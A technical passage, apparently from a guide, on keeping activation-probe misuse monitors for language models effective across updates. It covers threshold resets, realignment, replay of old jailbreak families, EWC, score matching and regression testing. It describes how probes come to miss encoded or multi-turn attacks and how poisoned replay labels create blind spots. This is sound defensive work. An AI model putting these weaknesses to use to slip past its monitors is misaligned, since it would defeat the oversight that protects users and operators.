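The repair that takes the least work is to reset the threshold. The developer scores stored benign prompts with the updated model and picks the threshold that flags the intended share. In Shire and Kim's first nine cases, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But resetting the threshold doesn't always restore recall. In the worst case, recall was 35% after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

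If the threshold is chosen without the benign prompts, to flag the same share of live traffic as before, it rises when attacks become more common and the probe misses more of them. In a simulation where the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

Realignment repairs the ranking. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a linear map A that converts the new activations into the old ones. The old probe then scores Ax instead of the new activation x. This repair worked in all 111 of Duan's cases that needed one. The standard for success was fairly low, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal-information monitors, the AUC was 0.855 before the update and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after the repair.

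But realignment doesn't reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on the 18 cases above and nine of their own fine-tunes. With an unrestricted linear map, the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map limited to rotations and reflections, this happened in 13. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards.

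These repairs suit different problems:

| What the developer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs, activations or low scores have changed, but error rates have not | Investigate: label a sample of the new conversations |
| After a backbone update, the false-positive rate is off target, but recall on each attack family is fine once the threshold is corrected | Reset the threshold |
| After a backbone update, recall on some families is still low with the corrected threshold | Realign, then reset the threshold; retrain if recall is still low |
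| With the same backbone, new benign uses cause false alarms | Retrain with those examples and the old attacks |
| With the same backbone, the probe misses a new or changed attack | Retrain with examples of the attack and the old attacks |
| Measured errors have changed, but so has the judge | Investigate: test the judge on hand-labelled conversations |

The developer needs both stored and recent benign prompts to tell whether the system or its users have changed. If the stored prompts get new scores, something in the system has changed. If they score as before but recent benign prompts score higher, the users have changed, and a threshold based on the stored prompts would be out of date. Both sets must come from a source the developer trusts, because a repair based on bad data can make the probe miss attacks it used to catch.

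## Replaying old attacks in every retraining

A replay set is a store of older examples that the developer mixes into the training data at each retraining. It supplies attacks that are missing from a week of traffic, so the new probe doesn't have to detect them by their resemblance to common misuse. Training a linear probe on a few thousand extra prompts takes very little compute. Most of the effort goes into collecting the prompts, labelling them correctly and deciding how heavily to weight them.

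### What to store

The developer should keep the full text of every prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, and not only the activations, because the prompts have to be run through the new model after a backbone update. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies keep language models up to date, notes that replaying stored features requires compatibility between model versions. Rerunning a few thousand prompts is simpler than realigning their stored activations.

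Each prompt also needs a record of its attack family, its source, its date and the version of the labeling rules used to label it. The developer can use the source to check that the harmful examples don't all come from testers and the harmless ones all from users. The developer can use the date to check whether recall is lower on newer attacks, and the rules version to find which prompts need new labels after the rules change. Privacy rules may require the developer to delete an attack taken from a user's conversation after some time. Before that deadline, a tester can write a replacement that uses the same technique.

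A wrong label in the replay set does lasting damage, because every later version of the probe trains on it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* reports two tests of tampering with the stored examples of a network-attack detector. Changing all the labels cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.5%, even when the detector stored only 1% of its data. This is an extreme case that any developer would notice.

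In the second test, the researchers added a timing pattern to some stored examples and labelled them harmless. This tampering was harder to notice because overall accuracy stayed above 97%, even though in most cases the detector let through nearly every attack that had the pattern. The developer should therefore restrict who can edit the replay set and have a second person review each change.

### Splitting each family into two parts

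The developer already uses the 2,000 prompts in the hypothetical red-team set to monitor the deployed probe, so those can't go into training. Suppose testers write another 100 prompts for each of the 20 families. The developer replays the new prompts in every retraining and uses the original 2,000 only for testing.

The two parts must not share underlying requests. If a tester encodes one request in three ways and two versions go into training, the third is a poor test, because the probe may recognise the request itself. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks matched requests in the short training data, and removing these left 436 in their clean test set. A random split by prompt would have left matching requests in both parts. Prompts based on the same jailbreak template should stay in the same part for the same reason.

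If testers have only a few examples of an attack technique, such as 40, most should go into the test set. A probe can learn a lot from ten examples, but a test on ten prompts can measure recall only in steps of ten percentage points.

### Matched harmless prompts

For each attack family, the replay set should include harmless prompts with the same surface features, such as the same encoding, a similar length or the same number of turns. Suppose nobody pastes encoded text into the hypothetical service for a week. If the replay set held only attacks, they would be the only training examples with x₂ = 1 in the two-feature example. Training would raise the weight on x₂, and the new probe would flag harmless configuration files when programmers pasted them in again.

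The Gemini researchers had security experts collect harmless requests that look like attacks, such as questions about how a past breach worked or requests to review code for weaknesses. They also generated conversations that resemble a gradual escalation but never become harmful. For some attack families, these are harder to write than the attacks, because the writer has to remove the harm while keeping the format and subject.

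### The weighted loss

At each retraining, the developer runs any new prompts through the backbone, combines the replay set with the traffic sample, and minimises

J = L_traffic + Σ_f λ_f L_f + penalty

L_traffic is the mean loss on the traffic sample, and L_f is the mean loss on the replayed examples of family f, including the matched harmless prompts. λ_f sets how much that family counts. The penalty is the usual one on large probe weights. Because L_f is a mean, testers can add prompts to a family without increasing that family's influence on the others.

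These figures leave out the matched harmless prompts for now. If every example counts equally, the 100 encoded attacks make up 0.05% of the 202,000 examples, which corresponds to λ_f = 100/200,000 = 0.0005. If the developer counts every replayed prompt ten times, the family's share rises to 1,000 of 220,000, or about 0.45%.

A share of 0.05% can be too small. In the two-feature example, hold the offset at −2 and the second weight at 0. The probe catches an encoded attack once the topic weight exceeds 5, because the attack's topic feature is 0.4 and 0.4 × 5 = 2. Now suppose the penalty in the earlier formula for a regularised logistic probe has a strength of 10, and ignore the other families. When the topic weight is 5, raising it slightly has three effects on the total loss:

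| Part of the loss | Calculation | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 200 common attacks from traffic | 200 × 0.047 | −9.5 |
| 100 replayed encoded attacks | 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 | −20 |
| Penalty | 10 × 5 | +50 |

The penalty grows faster than the losses fall, so training settles on a weight below 5 and the probe misses the attack despite the replay. If each replayed attack counts ten times, the second rate becomes −200, and training moves the weight above 5. A weaker penalty would also work but would let the probe fit noise in its other weights.

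The replay set already supplies most of the 2,200 harmful examples. Only about 200 of them, or 9%, are common attacks from the traffic sample, and counting each replayed prompt ten times cuts that share to 1%. The probe could then get worse at detecting the most common misuse. To prevent this, the developer can treat common misuse as its own family and give it a weight too.

### What heavier weights cost, and how to choose them

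Heavier weights cause more false positives wherever the probe can't separate attacks from harmless prompts. Suppose 10 replayed attacks and 50 harmless prompts from the traffic sample have nearly identical activations. A logistic probe gives all 60 a probability of harm close to the weighted share of attacks among them. That share rises from 10/60, or 17%, with equal weights to 100/150, or 67%, when each attack counts ten times.

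With a threshold of 50%, the second probe flags all 60. The 50 harmless prompts in the sample represent about 2,500 conversations a week on the whole service, a quarter of the 10,000 wrong flags allowed at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If these wrong flags push the probe over its limit, the developer has to raise the threshold, which lowers recall on other attack families.

Weighting also shifts every score. If each harmful example counts k times, the probe learns odds of harm that are k times as high, which adds about ln k to each score, or 2.3 for k = 10. The developer therefore needs a new threshold after each change of weights.

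To choose the weights, the developer can try counting each replayed prompt 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 times and compare the results. For each setting, they fit the probe on four-fifths of the replay prompts and measure recall on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth has been left out once. Prompts based on the same request stay in the same fifth. The developer sets the threshold using harmless traffic that the probe hasn't trained on. This takes 25 fits, which is practical for a linear probe.

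A sensible choice is the smallest weight at which every family reaches the developer's required recall without lowering recall on common misuse. If recall on one family is still too low, the developer can raise that family's λ_f alone. The developer shouldn't use prompts reserved for testing to choose weights, because that would make the later test results too optimistic.

In their overall measure of error, Kramár and colleagues counted a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless request that resembles an attack. By that standard, a developer could accept more false positives on the matched harmless prompts to get better recall, as long as false positives on ordinary traffic don't increase.

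### Replaying everything or a selection

A developer using a linear probe should normally replay the whole replay set. The hypothetical set adds 2,000 attacks and about as many harmless prompts to 200,000 conversations, so leaving some out would save almost no computing time. Storage rules and the cost of reliable labels limit the set's size long before computing time does.

Very long prompts are an exception if the probe scores every token. A prompt of a million tokens produces about 10 gigabytes of activations, so a hundred of them would take a terabyte. Training on long prompts took far more resources for Kramár and colleagues because the activations didn't fit into their processors' memory, and they had to keep moving data in and out. A developer with such prompts has to choose which examples to replay, or use a design such as the rolling-window probe.

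The simplest options are to replay the same number of attacks from each family or to replay each family in proportion to how common it is. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System* compares the two on network data that arrived in four rounds and included harmless traffic and seven types of attack. The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that rare attacks count as much as harmless traffic.

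| Share of old data stored | Macro-F1, proportional | Macro-F1, equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.972 | 0.964 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 10% | 0.991 | 0.996 |

Without replay, the detector's macro-F1 was 0.35, although its accuracy was still 77% because most traffic is harmless. Using replay made far more difference than how the replayed examples were chosen. The differences between the columns are too small to interpret, because one attack type had only two test examples and missing one of them would lower macro-F1 by about 0.04.

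Hazard and colleagues tested a rule that stores the examples to which a model assigns the lowest probability. They trained T5, a language model, on 15 text-classification tasks in sequence and kept 2% of the data, or 300 examples. Their rule gave a final average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for random storage. But their rule also guaranteed equal numbers of examples from each task, which random storage didn't.

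A fairer comparison in the same paper separates the effect of choosing surprising examples from the effect of how and when examples are stored. With 300 stored examples, a random selection that ignored task boundaries scored 70.6%. Randomly selecting equal numbers from each task, and storing them after training on that task, scored 72.3%. Choosing the most surprising examples from each task scored 73.0%. Equal numbers and the timing of storage therefore accounted for 1.7 of the 2.4 points gained. Random selection did slightly better than choosing the most surprising examples with 150 stored examples (71.5% against 71.4%), but worse with 1,500 (73.0% against 74.6%).

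This rule doesn't transfer easily to a probe. Hazard and colleagues measured how improbable the model found the whole text, but a probe outputs only a score for harm, so its loss measures only how well it predicted the label. When they selected examples by the loss on the label, accuracy fell to 61.2%, probably because some classes filled the store and others never entered it. A probe's highest-loss examples will include many with wrong labels. It makes more sense to have a person check these examples than to fill the replay set with them.

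Other methods choose typical examples, examples near the boundary between classes, or examples that differ as much as possible from each other. When retraining a misuse probe can't include every old attack, a reasonable approach is to take equal numbers from each family and cover as many different underlying requests as possible within each one, because the probe learns more from ten different requests than from ten versions of the same request.

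### Results from language models

Most recent replay research is about whole language models that learn one task after another. In the table, joint training means training on all the tasks at once. Each figure is the average score, in percent, across 15 tasks after the model has learned the last one. Figures in different rows aren't comparable because the models and data differ.

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed old examples at widening intervals, measured by how much the model's weights had changed. *GeRe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replayed the same 1,000 general texts throughout and no examples from the earlier tasks. Its own method also limited how far the model's last-layer activations on those texts could move.

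| Study and model | No replay | Simple replay | The study's own method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and colleagues, T5 | 7.4 | 69.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | 36.0 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 77.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 37.5 | 39.3 | 74.5 | 81.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, small added set of weights trained | 73.4 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 80.3 |

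Joint training did best in every row. A developer who refits a linear probe from scratch on all the old and new data is already doing joint training, so they don't need the schedules in these papers. The schedules are more relevant to a warm-started probe that trains on small batches. A batch of 64 examples from the hypothetical data would contain 0.03 encoded attacks on average, so a short warm-started run might train on very few of them.

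Alboushy and colleagues, whose web-attack classifier did better with old data than without, suggest reserving a fixed share of each batch for old examples. Zhang and colleagues tried this with four replayed texts in every batch of 64. Task accuracy with simple replay rose from 39.3% to 44.0% when they trained all the weights, but fell from 75.5% to 73.4% when they trained only the small set of added weights.

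Their results also show that one replay weight doesn't suit every setup. When they trained all the weights, multiplying the weight of the activation term by 100 raised task accuracy from 70.3% to 74.1%. When they trained the small added set of weights instead, the same change cut task accuracy from 75.1% to 63.9% and raised the score on a general-knowledge test by only 0.6 points.

Replaying general text alone wouldn't preserve a misuse probe's ability to detect old attacks. Training a language model on new tasks can damage general abilities that the old tasks also need, and general text helps preserve them. Training a probe on a frozen backbone can't damage those abilities, and general text doesn't show the probe which encoded requests are harmful.

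Replay can also do harm. In *Beyond Retention*, Meng (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence: judging the stance of a text, summarising meetings, writing Python code and answering science questions.

| Task, in training order | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | 63.0% | 76.0% |
| Meeting summaries (overlap with reference) | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Code | 10.50% | 8.37% |
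| Science questions | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Meng argues that mixing in old examples disrupts the precise weights that code needs. The evidence for this is thin, because the code scores are low in both cases and Meng reports no repeated runs. The score on science questions may be lower simply because the model saw less of the new task, if the replayed examples used up some of the 700 training steps fixed for each task.

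A linear probe has a single set of weights for all 20 families. Replaying 19 of them may shift those weights so that the probe detects the twentieth less well, even though average recall would still rise. A different λ_f may then help, or the developer may need a probe with more than one direction.

### Memorised wording

A probe can learn the wording of the replayed prompts instead of the technique. A linear probe with 5,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 prompts if it is trained only on them. The 200,000 traffic conversations and the penalty limit this, but weighting the replayed prompts heavily reduces the effect of both.

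The developer can check whether the probe has memorised some of the replayed attacks by testing it on attacks kept out of training. If it catches 99% of the replayed attacks in a family but only 70% of the held-out ones, it probably has. Giving the replayed attacks less weight may help, but adding attacks with new underlying requests helps more, because it makes the old wording less useful for telling attacks from harmless prompts.

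Language models can write some of the new examples, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for the narrative attacks. Rewriting can remove the harm from a request, so Kramár and colleagues used another model to check that the response to each new prompt was harmful. They also had a model revise its prompts repeatedly after feedback, but this was not significantly better than asking for them once.

Synthetic variants should stay in the same part of the split as the prompt they came from. They also need matched harmless versions from the same generator, or the probe may learn to recognise the generator's style. Jiang and colleagues warn that the quality of generated replay data can drift. The developer can limit this drift by generating variants only from prompts that people wrote, not from earlier variants.

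### An ageing replay set

To check whether the stored prompts still represent current attacks, testers can write ten new prompts for each attack family every quarter, without looking at the stored ones. The developer scores the new prompts with the deployed probe before adding any to the training data.

Suppose the probe catches 90% of last year's test prompts across several families but only 60% of the new ones. Then the techniques have changed, and the replay set needs more recent examples. After recording the scores, the developer can add half of the new prompts to the replay set and the rest to the test set. A family may also have too few examples. In the Gemini data, the training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 prompts, which may be one reason the probes missed so many of them.

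Testers usually write attacks from families they already know, so quarterly additions don't cover techniques nobody has thought of. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of attack detection in security logs, concludes that results on known attacks overstate how well a detector will handle the next attack. It also tests its detection methods on a public record of 1.05 billion logins that includes 169 simulated attack cases. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the main methods found none of the 169. One combined method raised a single correct alert, with evidence that covered 19 cases. Part of the failure came from having only one kind of log, so the attacks' unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the result.

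Replay doesn't directly protect against attack families that nobody has collected. The probe may still catch them if they resemble something in its training data. In Fomin's tests on held-out datasets, this held for some attacks but not others. The developer has to find the rest in other ways, such as using outside testers, published jailbreaks, and a slower check on a random sample of conversations that the probe didn't flag.

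### When to retire a family

An attack family that disappears from traffic should stay in the replay set, because attackers can easily return to old techniques. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* focuses on this case. When an attack on a communication network recurs, the paper's method retrains the detector on data from the earlier occurrence, which works only if someone has kept that data. For a linear probe, keeping 100 prompts from an inactive family takes so little storage and computing time that there is rarely a reason to delete them.

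A developer may have better reasons to remove a family from the harmful examples. If new rules permit the requests, the developer should relabel them as harmless and keep them, so that the probe learns to stop flagging them. If the service no longer accepts a kind of input, such as uploaded files, the developer can archive attacks that depend on it until the service accepts it again.

A family may also be redundant. To find out, the developer fits the probe with and without the family and compares recall on the family's test prompts at the same false-positive rate. If recall doesn't fall without it, the other families already cover the technique, and the developer can lower the family's λ_f or stop replaying it. The developer should still keep using the test prompts, because a later change to the other families could remove that coverage.

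## Limiting the change between versions or keeping the old probe running

Replay needs the old attack prompts, which a developer doesn't always have. Privacy rules may have forced the developer to delete them, or another team may have trained the old probe. The developer can still use the old probe to limit what a new version loses, either by training the new version so that its weights or scores stay close to the old ones, or by running both probes together. The developer can also give each rare attack family its own probe.

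### Penalising distance from the old weights

The usual penalty on a logistic probe pulls its weights towards zero. The developer can pull them towards the old weights instead by minimising

J = L_new + λ‖w − w_old‖²

where L_new is the total loss on the new training data. A weight that the new data don't use then stays where it was, even when training runs to convergence.

If the weight does affect the probe's scores on the new data, the result depends on λ. In the two-feature example, the old encoding weight is 3. Suppose the new data include 1,000 harmless prompts with encoded text, and the topic weight stays at 4 and the offset at −2. The probe needs an encoding weight below 2 to stop flagging harmless files and above 0.4 to keep catching encoded attacks.

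| λ | Encoding weight | Score of harmless encoded file | Score of encoded attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.57 | −2.57 | −0.97 |
| 100 | 1.32 | −0.68 | +0.92 |
| 500 | 2.40 | +0.40 | +2.00 |

With λ = 10, the retrained probe stops detecting the attack. With λ = 500, it keeps the old false alarms, because the penalty preserves the old probe's mistakes as strongly as what it learned correctly. Any λ between about 32 and 250 works here, but the developer needs at least a few encoded attacks to find that range.

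Small changes also add up. If the developer ties each version to the previous one, with λ = 100 and similar data each week, the encoding weight falls to 1.32, then 0.45, then −0.10, and after the third retraining the probe no longer detects the attack. Tying every version to the same well-tested one keeps the weight at 1.32, although that version will eventually be out of date.

Theory also suggests a stronger penalty for a longer series of updates. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best fixed λ for T updates grows as T/ln T, so 52 updates need about three times the λ that ten do. If the right answer varies from task to task, any fixed λ eventually gives a higher average error as tasks accumulate. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia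 and colleagues, 2025) shows that raising λ from one update to the next, or training for fewer steps each time, helps in the worst case. Karpel and colleagues' proof assumes that each update has no more examples than the model has weights, but the hypothetical developer has 200,000 examples and about 5,000 weights. The developer should therefore choose λ by testing rather than from the formula.

### Weighting the penalty by importance

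Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argued that an equal penalty on every weight is too severe, because the network then remembers the old task only by failing to learn the new one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to important weights more:

J = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Ωᵢ (wᵢ − w_old,i)²

The importance Ωᵢ is usually the average squared gradient of the loss on the old data. For a logistic probe, that is the average of (p − y)² xᵢ², where p is the old probe's probability of harm and y is 1 for harmful examples and 0 for benign ones. The developer can calculate Ωᵢ once and then delete the old data.

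Examples the model classifies confidently and correctly add almost nothing to the importance this formula calculates, a flaw that matters for misuse probes. Liu and Chang (2026) showed this in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, and their remedy is to reverse the sign of the scores when calculating importance. For a probe, this means replacing p with 1 − p. The table shows how much one old example adds to the importance of the encoding weight, before averaging.

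| Old example with encoded text | p | Standard EWC | With reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the old probe catches | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.87 |
| The same attack, wrongly labelled benign | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.005 |
| Harmless file that the old probe flags | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Under standard EWC, a false alarm counts over 100 times as much as a caught attack. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) removes the effect of confidence. On a linear probe, Wiest's basic version sets Ωᵢ to the average of xᵢ².

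It is unclear how much these corrections help. In one of Liu and Chang's image tests, final accuracy after ten updates was 5.8% with standard EWC and 58.9% with reversed scores. Wiest's correction gained only 2.0 percentage points over EWC on a different image dataset, with settings chosen on separate validation data. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) points out that researchers calculate importance in several ways and often don't say which, so published EWC results could probably be improved in many cases.

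Results for EWC itself also vary. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that networks trained with EWC on altered images of digits forgot much less than those trained ordinarily, but learned new tasks slightly more slowly. But in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, a network-attack detector trained with EWC forgot nearly as much as one with no protection against forgetting when new types of attack arrived.

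### Matching the old probe's scores

Instead of comparing weights, the developer can train the new probe to give stored prompts the same scores as the old one did:

J = L_new + λ Σ (s_new(x) − s_old(x))²

The sum runs over the stored prompts, which don't need labels. In the two-feature example, a new probe with weights 10 and 0.6 and an offset of −2 gives the encoded attack its old score of +2.6 and the harmless encoded file a score of −1.4, which removes the false alarm.

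This works only if the stored prompts include encoded attacks. If the developer matches scores only on ordinary harmless prompts and plain attacks, the topic weight stays near 4 and the offset near −2, but the encoding weight can still fall, so the probe misses encoded attacks. Matching scores on the harmless files as well would preserve the false alarms on them.

For a linear probe, score matching is itself a weight penalty. Leaving out the offset, the added term equals

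λ (w − w_old)ᵀ M (w − w_old), with M = Σ xxᵀ

M is a 5,000 × 5,000 table of numbers, which takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. A developer who has to delete old prompts could keep M, if privacy rules allow it, and get the same result. However, M describes activations from one backbone, so the developer would need the prompts again after a backbone update.

### Training against negative flips

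A negative flip is a prompt that the old version classifies correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method to reduce such flips in image classifiers. It reported that two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy (78.3%) disagreed on 10.4% of test images because their training had started from different random weights. Different starting weights can also make attention probes disagree, but not regularised logistic probes.

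Their method, focal distillation, matches the old model's outputs but gives more weight to examples that the old model got right. Each example's weight is

α + β × (1 if the old model was correct, otherwise 0)

With α = 1 and β = 5, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of test images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary matching (β = 0) lowered negative flips only to 3.90%, and matching only the correct examples (α = 0, β = 1) lowered them to 5.25%. Raising β to 20 raised both negative flips and errors above their levels with no matching. When the new model also had to learn 500 more classes, focal distillation reduced negative flips only from about 8% to 7%.

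*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses that harder case. During training, the method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of new classes, which forces the model to learn wider margins for old ones. To limit the harm to new classes, it also trains the model to match the outputs of both the old model and a separately trained new one. On the CIFAR-100 images, flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3%. Errors on old classes fell by six points, but overall errors fell by only 0.6 points, so the model probably made more mistakes on new classes. A misuse probe has the same two classes in every version, so the bonus has no direct equivalent.

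Another option is to limit flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that treats the limit as a constraint, then approximates it with a matching term. For a linear probe, the developer could impose the limit exactly by requiring every stored attack that the old probe caught to score above the threshold. Each requirement is a linear inequality, and if no probe satisfies them all, the developer finds out before release.

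The closest evidence to a misuse probe comes from Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They updated detectors every three months and measured the share of malware that each update stopped catching. These results are for a linear detector on past and current apps:

| Training method | Malware lost per update | F1 |
|---|---|---|
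| New data only | 6.13% | 80.7% |
| EWC | 6.16% | 80.5% |
| Replay of 200 apps | 5.24% | 82.4% |
| Output matching on new data | 2.92% | 84.7% |
| Focal distillation | 1.71% | 85.6% |
| Focal distillation and replay | 1.28% | 85.6% |
| All data so far | 2.38% | 86.5% |

The EWC result is weak evidence about weight penalties in general, because the researchers set λ to only 0.001. Output matching worked without stored apps, perhaps because a few malware families dominate for years and new samples resemble old ones. It would help less with an attack that does not closely resemble anything in recent traffic.

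Focal distillation also made some detectors worse at catching malware. For a small neural network on a second dataset, recall fell from 84.9% to 81.3% on past and current apps and from 70.8% to 61.9% on current and future apps. A detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose, so a low flip rate is an improvement only if recall doesn't fall.

### Running the old and new probes together

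The developer can leave the old probe unchanged and flag a prompt if

s_old > T_old or s_new > T_new

The pair's false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two probes' rates. If each probe flags 0.05% of benign prompts, the pair flags at most 0.1%.

Running both probes requires a higher threshold for each. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, cutting each probe's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% raises its threshold from 3.09 to 3.29. The old probe's recall on the rare family drops from 66% to 58%, which is still far better than relying on a new probe that no longer detects the family. The two probes will often flag the same benign prompts, so the developer can measure their combined false positive rate and lower the thresholds until it reaches 0.1%.

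Keeping the old probe running also keeps its false alarms. In the two-feature example, it scores harmless encoded files at +1 and encoded attacks at +2.6, so raising its threshold from 0 to 1.8 separates them. If a harmless file scored higher than the attack, no threshold would separate the two.

False positives add up if the developer keeps adding versions. Five probes with a 0.1% false positive rate each could produce 50,000 wrong flags a week on the hypothetical service. Keeping the total at 0.1% would limit each probe to 0.02%, which would lower recall on the rare family to 48%. The developer should retire an old version once the new one matches it on every family.

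The developer can instead average the two probes' scores. For linear probes, this is the same as averaging their weights, so the developer can deploy a single probe, which takes less compute than running both. Averaging the old weights (4, 3) with the traffic-trained ones (4, 0) gives (4, 1.5), which scores the encoded attack at +1.1 and the harmless file at −0.5. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models reduced negative flips as effectively as averaging their predictions. But the averaged probe misses an attack if the new probe scores it further below the threshold than the old probe scores it above.

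Choosing which version to trust for each prompt would be harder. Yan and colleagues found that although negative flips had fairly high uncertainty, it didn't clearly separate them from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models' answers.

After a backbone update, the developer has to refit or realign the old probe too, and refitting requires its original training data.

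### A separate probe for each rare family

A developer can also train a small probe for each rare family f, using its attacks and matched harmless prompts, and flag a prompt if

s_main > T_main or s_f > T_f for any family f

Retraining the main probe then does not change the family probes. For encoded text, weights of 10 and 1 and an offset of −3 give the attack a score of +2 and the harmless file a score of −2. Running 21 probes on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about a thousandth as much computation as running the 4-billion-parameter classifier.

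The false-positive limit is tighter. If the main probe is allowed to flag 0.08% of benign prompts, each of 20 family probes can flag only 0.001%. In a sample of 200,000 benign prompts, only about two would score above a threshold that strict, which is too few to set it reliably. Running each family probe only on prompts with the relevant format makes the limit easier to meet. Encoded text appears in about 0.5% of the hypothetical traffic, so a probe that flags 1% of harmless encoded prompts adds about 0.005 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate.

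Family probes fail on attacks that fit none of the families, and may fail on attacks that combine two techniques. The developer also has to refit the probes when the technique or the backbone changes.

### Choosing a method

| Constraint | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The developer has the old probe but no old prompts | Run both probes, or penalise distance from the old weights |
| The developer may keep statistics but not prompts | Match scores using M |
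| Old attack prompts are available but their labels are unreliable | Match scores, after checking that the old probe catches them |
| The service can deploy only one probe | Match scores, or average the weights |
| The main probe can't learn a rare family without losing others | Train a separate probe for that family |
| The backbone is changing | Refit on stored prompts, or realign the old probe first |

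No published study appears to have tested these methods on successive versions of an activation probe. Score matching has the best indirect support, from the linear malware detectors. Running the old probe alongside the new one depends less on such evidence, because an unchanged probe on an unchanged backbone gives every old attack the same score as before. A developer with a replay set can use it to refit the probe and keep the old version running for the first few weeks, with thresholds set for the two probes together.

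## Testing a new version against the old one before release

Before a new version replaces the old one, the developer has to find out whether it has lost any attack family. The main tool is a regression suite, a fixed set of test prompts, grouped by attack family and never used for training, that every new version must pass. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Set both versions to the same false-positive rate on fresh benign traffic.
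2. Score the same attack prompts with both.
3. Compare their recall on each attack family.
4. List the negative flips.
5. Apply a release rule written before anyone saw the results.
6. Run the new version in shadow, which means that it scores live traffic but its flags have no effect.
7. Release it to a small share of users first, and keep the old version ready to take over again.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen test suite automatically after any change to the model, the prompt template or the underlying documents. It also recommends including failures already seen in use, which for a misuse probe are attacks that got past an earlier version.

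### Setting both versions to the same false-positive rate

Comparing two versions at different false-positive rates can be misleading. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents in which a language model checks each request against a written list of what the agent may do. Adding a second list, of forbidden requests, raised the share of attacks caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, but it also raised the share of legitimate requests blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. The improvement in detection may therefore come only from stricter blocking.

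To set both probes to the same false-positive rate, about 0.1%, the hypothetical developer takes 200,000 conversations from the latest week, which neither version has trained on. The developer ranks them by each version's score and has people label each ranking from the top down until they have found 200 benign conversations. The version's threshold goes just below the score of the 200th. This takes about 400 labels per version, and fewer than 800 in total if the two lists overlap. Choosing thresholds that flag 0.1% of the whole sample would be a mistake, because about 200 of the conversations are harmful and would account for many of the flags.

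The old version needs a new threshold for this comparison too, because the developer set its current one on older traffic. The test results should also include the old version's recall at its current threshold, to show any loss caused by changing the threshold.

The suite should include matched harmless prompts for each attack family, and the developer should compare false alarms on those too, because classifiers with matched rates on ordinary traffic can still differ on them. Cunningham and colleagues matched their classifiers on WildChat, but the probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

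Rerunning the old version is safer than reusing its stored results. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that judge whether videos are physically possible, fixing an error in the test code changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

### Recall by family and negative flips

If recall on one of 20 attack families falls from 96% to 40% and the others don't change, mean recall falls by only 2.8 points (56/20). A developer could easily accept that drop in exchange for fewer false alarms.

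Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, found a similar pattern when they compared successive versions of text classifiers. On one dataset, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly before extra spaces were added, the share on which the classifier passed a test of its robustness to those spaces fell from 69% to 45%.

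A probe's developer can use the same method to check whether the new probe misses attacks because of their technique, such as encoding, or their topic. The developer takes plain harmful requests that both probes catch, encodes them, and compares the probes' recall on the encoded requests. If the new probe misses more of them, the encoding caused the extra misses rather than the topic.

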